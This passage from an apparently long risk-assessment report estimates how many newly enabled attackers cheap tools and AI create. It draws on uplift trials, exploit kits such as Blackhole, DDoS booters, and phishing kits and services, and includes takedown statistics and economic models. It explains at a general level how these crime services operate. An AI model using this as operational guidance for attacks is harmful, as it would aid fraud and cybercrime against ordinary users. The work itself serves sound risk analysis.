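| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |

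The trial in the last row is too large to be practical. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million with 153 participants. According to METR, most of that was fixed costs, but 60,000 people would still need a great many laboratories. With ten people per group, as in Reflection's trial, even a group in which everyone failed would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

A trial with only a few successes has much the same problem. In Active Site's trial, the group with AI had one fewer success than the group without it. That is too small a difference to show that AI made people less capable, though scaled up it would be a loss of 1.4 percentage points, or 14,000 people in a group of a million. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the upper end of the plausible range at a gain of six or seven percentage points, or 60,000 to 70,000 newly capable people in the same group.

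Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that made more than 50,000 people in a million newly capable.

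Rare talent is even harder to detect. If one novice in a thousand could complete the work with AI, a group of 20 million would contain 20,000 such people. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would have about a 7% chance of including at least one.

The 1.2 million figure is only an upper bound, so an assessor who enters it as the expected number of capable people makes as bad a mistake as one who enters zero. The true number could be anywhere in that range. To narrow it, the assessor needs other evidence, such as how far people got before they failed. If 30% of volunteers pass each of three stages, the share who would pass all three is 2.7% if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others, and 30% if the same people pass every time. The true share is probably above 2.7%, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty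 by recording which participants pass which stages.

### From a finished task to an attack

Completing the task in a trial is much less than completing an attack, which is a good objection to figures like 1.2 million. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone who succeeded could complete a whole project alone. The bound of 1.2 million therefore applies to people who can do the tested part, and fewer people could carry out the attack.

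An invented example shows how much smaller it could be. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 1.2 million could also do everything else the attack requires, and that one in ten thousand of those would try in a given year. That leaves 1,200 capable people and about one attempt every eight years. That rate would be too low to notice for fraud, but it would be a serious risk for an attack that could kill thousands.

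Forecasters seem to reason similarly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. They asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. A fivefold rise in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. One likely reason is that the forecast also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, which an improvement in novices' skills would not affect.

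These forecasts are opinions from people who had misjudged the trial itself. Their median prediction was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also dispute that the remaining obstacles are large. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

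The reply is weaker for cyberattacks, where the tested task is much closer to the real one. An intruder needs no laboratory or materials, and an AI agent that solves the challenge can also attempt the steps that follow. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Their challenges had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded networks, but many real systems aren't monitored either.

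## Exploit kits

The trade in exploit kits, which began around 2006, shows what real criminals, rather than volunteers in a trial, did once they could buy a skill they lacked. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the computer's owner never allowed, such as installing a program. An exploit kit ran on a web server and contained exploits for web browsers and their plug-ins. When someone opened a page connected to the kit, it checked which software the visitor had and tried an exploit for a known flaw that the software might have. If that worked, the kit installed the malware the customer had chosen.

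Exploit kit customers did not need to find flaws or write exploits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) calls such ready-made attacks "commodified", as opposed to attacks that require the attacker to do engineering work. But customers of these early attack services still needed some ability. The security firm Team Cymru (2011) installed more than 40 kits and described a range of technical skill that criminals needed to succeed with them.

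### From MPack to Angler

Three Russian programmers began testing a kit called MPack in June 2006. A year later they were selling it with a year of support, and it had a reputation for compromising hundreds of thousands of computers, according to The Register's *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007). In June 2007, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported the seller's claim that 45–50% of attacks succeeded. Screenshots from the control panel of a later kit, Blackhole, showed success rates of 9–14%. Changes in browsers may explain some of the difference, but sellers also had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

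Blackhole appeared in 2010 and became the most popular kit. Its author, Dmitry Fedotov, who called himself "Paunch", let customers rent a server with the kit already installed. He also ran a more exclusive kit called Cool. The prices below come from the news sites The Register and KrebsOnSecurity, and from *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012).

| Kit | Date | Price | What the customer got |
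|---|---|---|---|
| MPack | 2007 | $700–1,000 | The software and a year's support |
| Phoenix | 2009 | $400 | A licence for one web domain |
| Phoenix | By 2012 | From $2,200 | A licence for one web domain |
| Blackhole | About 2013 | $700 for three months or $1,500 a year | A licence |
| Blackhole | About 2013 | $200 a week or $500 a month | Use of the seller's server |
| Cool | About 2013 | $10,000 a month | Newer, less widely known exploits |

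Russian police arrested Fedotov and about a dozen others in October 2013, and a Moscow court sentenced him to seven years in April 2016 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). By then another kit, Angler, had taken over much of the market. Angler disappeared in June 2016, shortly after Russian police arrested the gang behind Lurk, malware used to steal from bank accounts.

Changes to browsers did more lasting damage to the trade. Adobe Flash, the plug-in that kits attacked most often, ran on more than a billion systems, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016). In January 2016, Oracle announced that the next major version of Java would no longer plug into the browser, and browsers later dropped Flash as well. Kit authors then had far fewer flaws they could exploit in large numbers of visitors' browsers.

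Criminals still attack people through web pages, but now they more often do it by deceiving the visitor. One such trick, ClickFix, uses a page to persuade people to run malicious commands themselves. According to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026), ClickFix accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team examined how attackers first got in. The decline of exploit kits is therefore poor evidence that their customers gave up crime.

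### Three jobs for three kinds of criminal

A Blackhole customer still needed malware and visitors to infect, but could buy both from other criminals. Grier and colleagues describe a market in which kit authors handled the break-in, traffic sellers brought visitors to the kit's page, and malware owners made money from the infected computers, for instance by stealing bank passwords or selling fake antivirus software.

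Traffic was cheap. One service, SellMeYourTraffic, paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to Blackhole. At the top price and a 9% success rate, the traffic for each infection cost about three cents. Some services sold finished infections, so the buyer only had to supply the malware.

Even the kit authors did little original research. An analysis of 18 exploits in the top 20 kits traced the crucial code in each to a security researcher, a security firm's blog or an espionage campaign, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013). However, Fedotov bought unpublished flaws through a partner, who announced a $100,000 budget. One researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that these exploits seemed to reach Blackhole once Cool's use of them became public. A purchased exploit could therefore reach many poorer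 customers after a few rich ones had used it.

### What researchers could count

Grier and colleagues had unusually good data on the malware. They took about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google Safe Browsing, a service that flags dangerous sites, and added a public list of addresses known to lead to kits. In spring 2012 these sources gave them more than 10,000 distinct malicious programs. They ran the programs on isolated machines, grouped them by behaviour and identified 32 families. Programs that spread by email attachment belonged to only six families, most of them old worms.

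Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses, and Incognito came second. The paper's summary attributes 92% of the addresses to nine kits, but that figure appears to include links that led straight to a malware file, where the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. Of the web domains where victims started, about 47% led to an identifiable kit. The finding that a few kits supported 32 malware families is also uncertain, because the paper matches only the 17 most visited families to kits. Blackhole delivered nine of those, but six never appeared with an identifiable kit.

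They could also estimate how many visits the malicious pages received, using records of the lookups that computers make to find a website. The ZeroAccess malware family accounted for 35% of the visits. The researchers did not count these visits as infections, since the same person might return several times.

None of this gives the number of customers, because one criminal could spread several malware families and many criminals could buy the same one. The number of domains doesn't give it either, because the domains hosting the exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours. A customer who kept a single page online by replacing each domain after 2.5 hours would use about 290 domains a month. The 1,075 Blackhole domains in the study could therefore belong to a handful of busy customers or to several hundred occasional ones.

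### The work-averse attacker

Counting software flaws would be a badly misleading way to estimate attacks when the number of attackers is unknown, because attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) notes that web attackers concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports that, across a million internet users, the top 10% of flaws carried 90% of the attacks for most types of software.

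Allodi and colleagues explain this by the cost of effort. Building a new exploit is expensive and keeping an old one running is cheap, so an attacker with a working exploit should wait until enough victims have installed the patch. In their model, the best time to wait before adding a new exploit is

*waiting time = (1/δ) × log(C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N)*

C is the cost of building the exploit and r is the revenue from each infected machine, so C/r is the number of machines an attacker must infect to recover the cost. N is the number of target machines, and Δθ is the extra share of them that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which people install patches, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when the cost is higher and less time when the exploit would reach more new machines. If the new flaw affects only machines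 that the attacker can already break into, Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to build the exploit.

They tested the model on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. They compared pairs of attacks on each computer and found that the later attack usually used the same flaw as the earlier one. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

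The main exception, in which attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, fits the theory because the second exploit was nearly a copy of the first and took almost no work to make. However, the statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

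Another possible explanation is that only a few people could write reliable exploits, and they had no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues think competition among sellers makes this unlikely, but they can't rule it out. Under either explanation, publishing another thousand flaws would not increase attacks proportionally.

The same reasoning applies to AI that finds flaws. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks, but making exploits easier to build could, because attackers in the model wait only while building a new exploit takes a lot of effort. That effort seems to be decreasing. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a working attack on Chrome from three flaws in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Google has since fixed all three flaws.

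However, the model can't be used to estimate the number of attackers, because it treats everyone with similar aims as a single decision-maker and the Symantec records don't identify who launched an attack. A thousand customers renting the same kit would leave the same signatures as one very active gang.

### Were the customers new to crime?

The best available count of Blackhole's customers comes from Group-IB, a Russian security firm that helped with the investigation. It said that Fedotov had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013). These figures are inconsistent if all the customers were renting at once, because $50,000 a month is the rent from only 100 customers at $500 a month, or 400 at the cheapest rate of $1,500 a year.

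Either the 1,000 customers are a total for the kit's three years, or the $50,000 leaves out money that went to partners and exploit sellers. The Russian Interior Ministry estimated that the gang earned about $2.3 million altogether. Spread over 1,000 customers, that is $2,300 each, or between four and five months of rent, which makes a running total the more likely reading. (The news site SecurityWeek describes roughly the same sum as damage caused, so it is not firm evidence either.)

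A single customer account could also represent more than one attacker, since it could belong to a gang or to a traffic service that used Blackhole for many clients. Well over 1,000 people could therefore have benefited from the kit, though the number using it in any one month was probably lower.

Many of these people seem to have been criminals already. Most of Blackhole's customers used it to build networks of computers infected with Zeus or Citadel, malware for robbing bank accounts. Making money from this malware requires ways to move stolen funds, which a beginner is unlikely to have. In the 2012 study, nine of the 17 most visited malware families also turned up outside the web-page attacks, such as in email attachments or pirated software, so their owners may simply have added a better way of spreading them.

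But criminals could also buy Zeus and similar malware ready-made, so using it doesn't prove experience. A newcomer with a few thousand dollars could have bought the malware, the kit and the traffic from different sellers. Grier and colleagues link the sale of such toolkits to a proliferation of separate networks of infected computers, which is at least consistent with new people entering the business. Nobody seems to have published the data that would settle this, such as customers' earlier criminal records or the dates they first appeared on criminal forums. There is better evidence for later DDoS-for-hire services because some of their customer databases leaked.

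Without that evidence, the kits can't show whether a forecaster in 2009 would have gone wrong by holding the number of attackers fixed. A count of newcomers would not have been enough, because their share of customers could differ from their share of the harm. KrebsOnSecurity estimates that Blackhole contributed to tens of millions of dollars in thefts from small and medium-sized businesses. If, purely for illustration, 900 of its 1,000 customers were newcomers and they stole a tenth of the money, a forecaster who ignored them would have underestimated the thefts by only 10%.

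### A few suppliers

Renting also limited how far the skill could spread. Schneier warned in 1998 about a program that anyone could copy and that could have a hundred thousand users in a week. Blackhole's author wanted to be paid, and he kept control of the servers he rented out. His thousand customers over three years were far fewer, and would add at most a tenth to Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the number of individual professional hackers today.

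Because customers depended on a few suppliers, the police could also cut off hundreds of them with one arrest. This would presumably hurt newcomers most, since they could not write exploits themselves. The effect didn't last, because customers could switch to other suppliers. Grier and colleagues had warned in 2012 that many other kits could replace any that disappeared. Soon after Fedotov's arrest, his former partner announced a $450,000 budget to buy flaws for a new kit.

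Exploit kits still exist, although the best-documented recent ones have served experienced attackers. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) reports that at least four espionage groups, most of them linked to Chinese state intelligence, used a Chrome exploit kit called BlueMoon in August and September 2026. The kit's code contained signs that its developers had used AI. The groups already had their own malware and targets, so this is a case of AI helping a supplier equip existing attackers.

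A kit can also spread beyond its first owners. Coruna, a collection of 23 iPhone exploits, passed from a commercial surveillance operation to state-linked spies and then to criminals seeking money, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, which cites Google's research. Shutting down the original supplier would do little to stop the criminals from using the copies they already had.

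## DDoS-for-hire services

Booters, also called stressers, are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it slows down or fails. Most customers use them to attack someone else, though the operators often claim to help people test their own servers. Researchers can count booter customers much more accurately than exploit kit customers, because hackers have leaked the databases of several booters and police have seized others.

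A booter customer needs no technical skill. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) describes how the customer buys a subscription, typically for $10 to $300 a month, and types the victim's address into a web form. The booter's server then sends requests to badly configured machines on the internet and forges the victim's address as the sender. The machines send their replies, which are much larger than the requests, to the victim.

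### Registered users, customers and attackers

Karami and colleagues studied leaked databases from two booters and collected public data from a third for eight weeks. They call the third VDO, and it was apparently the large service vDOS. The table also includes Europol's figures for Webstresser, from DW's *Europol takes down DDoS provider*, and US prosecutors' figures for IPStresser, from Krebs on Security.

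| Service | Period | Registered users | Paying users | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 to March 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | 483,373 |
| Lizard Stresser | December 2014 to January 2015 | 12,935 | 176 | 15,998 |
| VDO | December 2014 to February 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | 138,010 |
| Webstresser | Until April 2018 | 136,000 | Not given | 4 million |
| IPStresser | Until December 2022 | Over 2 million | Not given | 30 million |

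Most people who sign up for a DDoS-for-hire service never pay, and they may never attack anyone. Santanna, Durban and colleagues analysed 15 leaked databases in *Inside Booters*. In the ten with usable payment records, 935 of the 6,306 registered users, or about 15%, had launched an attack. Operators often delete records, so the true share may be higher. If the same share applied to IPStresser, its two million accounts would represent about 300,000 attackers, or fewer if some people had several accounts.

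Deleted records also make the attack totals unreliable. The vDOS database that leaked in 2016 listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, *Booting the Booters*, 2019). But the operators seem to have erased all attacks from before the end of March 2016 (Krebs on Security, 2016), so that total covers only a few months of a four-year business.

The databases contain email addresses but not ages. The people convicted of running or using booters were mostly between 17 and 22, and police believe that many customers are minors. Collier and colleagues say that attacks rise and fall with school holidays, although they detected no Easter effect in their own statistical model. Customers' motives are often petty. Some knock opponents offline during games, and teenagers have disrupted online exams at their schools. In research that Collier and colleagues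 cite, 98% of British victims and 89% of American ones were home users.

Most of these customers were probably newly enabled attackers. Few took even simple precautions, such as hiding their location with the anonymity network Tor, and many gave up when paying became slightly harder. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users paid, compared with 15% at Asylum Stresser and 23% at VDO, which both took PayPal. Publicity may have lowered Lizard Stresser's share by drawing more curious visitors, but when PayPal closed vDOS's accounts, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. People who could have launched the attacks themselves would presumably have found another way.

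### A few customers launch most of the attacks

The median attacker in the databases of Santanna and colleagues launched 17 attacks, and a quarter launched more than 50. One launched 2,308 in about eight days, about 136 times the median. At the booter service booter.tw, 60 of the 289 users with login records had logged in from three or more countries, which suggests that many were hiding their location. Those 60 users launched 58% of the attacks. Lizard Stresser's heaviest customer attacked a single server 1,468 times (Boing Boing, 2015), about 9% of the attacks in that service's database.

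Some heavy users may be resellers. Many smaller booters relied on vDOS to carry out their attacks, so one busy account could represent hundreds of people. Attacks may therefore be spread more evenly across individuals than they appear to be in the databases.

Assessors can easily get the forecast wrong if they multiply the number of newly enabled people by the average output of existing attackers. Suppose a new booter attracts 10,000 people who could not launch a DDoS attack before. Paying customers in Karami and colleagues' data averaged 92 attacks each, so an assessor using this method forecasts 920,000 attacks. But if only 15% of the newcomers attack anyone, and each of them launches 17 attacks, like the median attacker, the total is 25,500, about 3% of the forecast.

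The median probably gives too low a total, because some of the 1,500 active newcomers would be heavy users. Attackers in the ten databases averaged about 73 attacks each, which would give roughly 110,000 attacks. Uneven use doesn't bias this total as long as newcomers include the same share of heavy users as the attackers in the databases. The total would be too high if the most determined people are already attacking and the newcomers are less committed.

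The databases contain some evidence that newcomers would be less active. Seven booter.tw users logged in through Tor, and people who know how to hide their identity are probably more skilled than a typical newcomer. These seven launched an average of 514 attacks each, compared with 176 for all attackers on the service. The operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, personally launched 594 attacks. But a forecast based on light users would be badly wrong if even a few newcomers behaved like the customer who launched 2,308 attacks.

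Most booter attacks also do little harm. Half of the attacks in the leaked databases lasted no more than 4 minutes and 20 seconds, though customers restarted 58% of attacks within five minutes, so one long assault may be recorded as several attacks. Asylum Stresser earned about seven cents per attack. But booter attacks occasionally do serious damage. Attacks on British banks through Webstresser, where subscriptions started at €15 a month, cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to The Independent's *Webstresser*.

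### Arrests, takedowns and adverts

Collier and colleagues tested whether police action reduced the number of attacks. They used five years of records from honeypots, decoy machines that pose as the badly configured servers booters exploit. They also collected the running totals that booters publish on their websites, and found no sign that most operators made them up. The honeypots recorded about 97% of some common types of attack but only a third of all the attacks in Webstresser's partial logs.

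They fitted a regression model to the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, it is

*log(expected weekly attacks) = constant + 0.010 × weeks elapsed + effect of the month + effect of any intervention*

The second term means that attacks grew by about 1% a week, or roughly two-thirds a year. The estimated effect of an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which means 32% fewer attacks than the model would otherwise predict. Five events coincided with significant drops.

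| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a man over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

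Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. They are cautious about causes, particularly for court cases. The sentencing of Titaniumstresser's operator in 2017, for example, brought no significant drop. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI operation, and one of the booters soon returned under a new domain.

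From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts, at a cost of only a few thousand pounds, warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that DoS attacks are illegal. The slope of the UK trend in attacks fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the slope for the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. UK attacks began to grow again in August.

The vDOS sentencing came just before the adverts started, but its effect in the UK lasted about three weeks, so it doesn't explain six months without growth. Collier and colleagues conclude that UK attacks had been growing because of new users, rather than busier existing ones, and that the adverts kept new users out. This is unusually direct evidence against a fixed attacker population, but it comes from one campaign in one country, and existing customers looking for another booter may also have seen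 the adverts.

### When willingness is cheap to change

The adverts seem to have lowered the willingness rate, which a forecaster might otherwise treat as fixed. They didn't make anyone less able to attack, since booters were still open and cheap. A lower willingness rate could change an estimate a great deal. In the invented Case B, newcomers add $160 million a year in harm, and AI adds $50 million through existing attackers. Warnings that halved the share of newly enabled people who try an attack would prevent $80 million a year, more than the whole increase from existing attackers. Forecasters who count newly enabled attackers should therefore state how much deterrence they assume.

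However, deterrence that works on booter customers may not work on other attackers. Many customers thought that DDoS attacks were legal or nearly harmless, and learned otherwise from the adverts. Would-be bioterrorists already know that bioterrorism is illegal, so they would learn nothing from a similar warning. Even if a warning deterred 99% of would-be attackers, the remaining 1% could still cause a catastrophe when a single successful attack kills thousands.

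*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect on booter customers also faded soon after the adverts stopped, and that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. A forecaster can't assume that a single campaign will lower willingness permanently.

The warning adverts reached novices because they used a search engine to find booters. If novices turn to an AI system instead, its provider could give them a similar warning when they ask. Nobody could do this for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

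### How quickly booters return

Police have run much larger operations since 2018. In December 2022 they seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 came back, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The first operation reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Christmas may account for part of the drop, since attacks often decline then. The second operation had almost no measurable effect. The booters that returned after the first operation had 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. New booters replaced some of the lost ones, and the two largest existing booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both operations. Attacks may also have recovered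 because the customers who left were mainly light users, but Vu and colleagues lacked the data to check this.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users had commonly described booting as legal five years earlier but no longer did. This suggests that police changed some attitudes even though attacks recovered.

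Twenty-one countries took part in another round of the campaign, Operation PowerOFF, in April 2026. They shut down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent warnings to more than 75,000 users, according to ThaiCERT's *Operation PowerOFF Identifies Over 75,000 DDoS Users, Shuts Down 53 Illegal Domains* (2026). Seized databases held more than three million user accounts, according to The Brussels Times's *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Europol says the operation is now in a "prevention phase", which includes search adverts aimed at young people.

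In September 2026, the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, four years after seizing another domain connected to it. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that it had more than 550,000 users. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands of attacks, which would average fewer than two per user. Greig's account of the court documents mentions only hundreds of attacks.

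### The largest attacks in 2026

The biggest DDoS attacks are now far larger than those researchers bought from booters in 2018, which reached gigabits per second. Antipov (2026), in *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма*, reports that attacks of a terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second have become normal. Cloudflare counted more than 930 extremely large attacks in half a year. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, attributes the greater intensity to hijacked cloud servers and very large botnets, which are networks of infected machines that an attacker controls.

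Smaller attacks have also become more common. Cloudflare blocked over 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Network-layer attacks rose by 38% to 18.2 million, and short bursts rose by 208%, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

These figures don't show whether more people are attacking. Thousands of short attacks could come from one botnet operator or from thousands of booter customers. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need customer records like those in the leaked databases.

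## Phishing kits

Phishing means tricking people into typing a password or card number into a fake web page. A phishing kit contains a ready-made copy of a real login page, such as a bank's, and code that sends the phisher whatever victims enter. Phishers compete with one another in a way that booter customers do not, because once one thief has emptied an account, there is no money left in it for the next to steal. Ten times as many phishers may therefore steal much less than ten times as much money.

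Early kits were folders of files that phishers uploaded to a web server, often a hacked one. Phishers only had to change one line of code, to set the email address that would receive the stolen details. They still had to find a server, lure victims to the page and turn the passwords into money.

### Free kits with a hidden recipient

Many authors gave their kits away. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna explain in *There is No Free Phish* that these authors could still benefit, because hidden code in a kit could send them the details its users stole. Over two months from April 2008, the researchers collected 353 working kits from sites that offered free downloads and 150 from live phishing sites. They ran each kit on an isolated server, filled in its forms automatically and recorded every address that received the details. In 129 of the free kits (37%) and 61 of the live ones (41%), the code concealed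 at least one of those addresses.

Kit authors hid the extra recipients' addresses in simple ways. One kit that imitated Chase bank stored the victim's details in a variable named "message" and pieced together a second recipient's address in another named "messege". Other kits had comments telling users not to change that part of the code. Twenty of the 61 live kits sent data to addresses that also appeared in the free downloads, so their users had probably not noticed the hidden recipients.

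The 41% figure may be too high for phishers in general. Cova and colleagues could download a live kit only if the phisher had forgotten to delete the original package and left the folder open to the public. They found no kits on web domains that included the imitated company's name, and they think those domains belonged mainly to more experienced phishers.

Newcomers are more dangerous than their own skill suggests when their phishing kits secretly send the stolen data to someone else. A beginner who collects 50 bank passwords may not know how to move the money, so an assessor would reasonably assign the beginner a low harm per success. But if the kit's author also receives the passwords, the harm depends on what the author can do with them. In a count of attackers who make money, the author would look like one very productive existing attacker, even though dozens of newcomers found the victims.

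In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits between March 2016 and March 2017. That was about 16 times the number they found for off-the-shelf keyloggers, programs that record what people type. These are only potential victims, since a thief may never use a stolen password. The total doesn't show whether a few hundred phishers or many thousands were responsible.

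### Phishing by subscription

Subscription services took over most of the work that kits had left to their users. LabHost, which a criminal group set up in 2021, provided the fake pages, the hosting and a tool for managing attacks. *International investigation disrupts phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces Europol's description of a menu of more than 170 fake websites customers could deploy with a few clicks. Customers could also watch victims in real time and capture the one-time codes that many services require besides a password.

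Police from 19 countries shut down LabHost in April 2024 and arrested 37 people. By the start of that year, LabHost had 2,000 paying users, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* (2024). Just under 70,000 people in the UK had entered their details on these sites. Europol put the number of users at about 10,000.

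LabHost's income helps explain the difference between the two counts. It received $1,173,000, and the average fee was $249 a month, so customers paid for about 4,700 months of membership. That averages a little over two months for each of the 2,000 paying users, but would be only two weeks each if all 10,000 of Europol's users had paid. Most of the 10,000 had probably registered without paying, as most booter users did.

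Police and technology companies have since acted against several larger services. The figures below for Tycoon 2FA come from Piracy Monitor's *Tycoon 2FA phishing-as-a-service platform downed by Europol and a network of partners*. Those for Outsider Enterprise come from Fadilpašić's *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (2026) and ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026). The sources for Kratos are Trend Micro's *Law Enforcement Takes Down Kratos/Sneaky2FA Phishing Service, With an Assist From TrendAI* and Claessens's *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (2026).

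| Service | Date of action | Criminal customers | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabHost | April 2024 | 2,000 paying | 40,000 fake sites; 480,000 card numbers |
| Tycoon 2FA | March 2026 | "Thousands" | Tens of millions of emails a month; break-ins at nearly 100,000 organisations |
| Outsider Enterprise | June 2026 | Not given | Over a million web addresses; possibly more than 3.8 million card records |
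| Kratos | July 2026 | Over 1,800 | 15,000 campaigns a month |

LabHost and Kratos operated on this scale with only about 2,000 paying customers each. Europol says platforms like LabHost make cybercrime easier for unskilled hackers, "significantly expanding the pool of threat actors". This is plausible at $249 a month, and Cloudflare reports that Tycoon 2FA started at about $120. But the police haven't published how many customers had committed fraud before they subscribed, so the share of newly enabled attackers is as uncertain as it is for exploit kits.

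Arrests and seizures have not ended the trade. In July 2025 a UK court sentenced the developer and seller of one phishing kit to seven years in prison, according to the Swiss government, whose investigators helped identify him. Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked in mid-2025. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that it continued operating after the seizure of 330 domains.

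### Phishing as overfishing

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that phishing is a tragedy of the commons. In open waters, nobody owns the fish, so boats keep arriving until the average catch barely pays for the trip, and by then overfishing has shrunk the stock. Phishers likewise share a limited pool of money held by people who might fall for a fake page. The pool refills gradually, but it shrinks by at least as much as phishers take, and perhaps by more, because victims become careful with the money they have left.

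Let *E* be the total effort of all phishers and *H(E)* the amount they can go on stealing each year at that level of effort. An hour of phishing costs the phisher *a*, which is mainly the pay from other work the phisher could have done. New phishers join as long as the average hour earns more than that, so entry stops when

*H(E) / E = a*

The amount stolen rises with effort up to a peak and then falls, because enough phishing would leave almost nothing to steal. A single gang in control of all phishing would never go past the peak, but independent phishers do, because each keeps the money from an extra hour of work while the others bear most of the damage to the pool. An easier method lowers *a* and draws in more effort, which reduces the total once effort is past the peak. Herley and Florêncio therefore think that newcomers shrink the total as well as dividing it among more people.

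To see when this happens, suppose an hour of phishing earns $100, minus $1 for every thousand hours that all phishers together work during the year.

| Cost of an hour | Total effort when entry stops | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 30,000 hours | $2.1 million |
| $40 | 60,000 hours | $2.4 million |
| $20 | 80,000 hours | $1.6 million |

Theft peaks at $2.5 million, when attackers put in 50,000 hours. A tool that cuts the cost of an hour from $70 to $40 doubles their effort but raises theft by only 14%. A second tool that cuts it to $20 raises effort by another third but reduces theft by a third.

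Herley and Florêncio believe that phishing is already past its peak. They argue that effort can't settle below the peak, because newcomers would still find phishing profitable. They make an exception where peak effort would cost more than it earned, but they treat phishing as impossible there. The first row of the table is a counterexample. At $70 an hour, peak effort would cost $3.5 million and earn $2.5 million, yet phishing continues at 30,000 hours, where it breaks even. A cheaper tool then increases the total stolen. They also cite a survey estimate that 66% of people had already received phishing emails, which suggests that few untouched victims remained in 2008.

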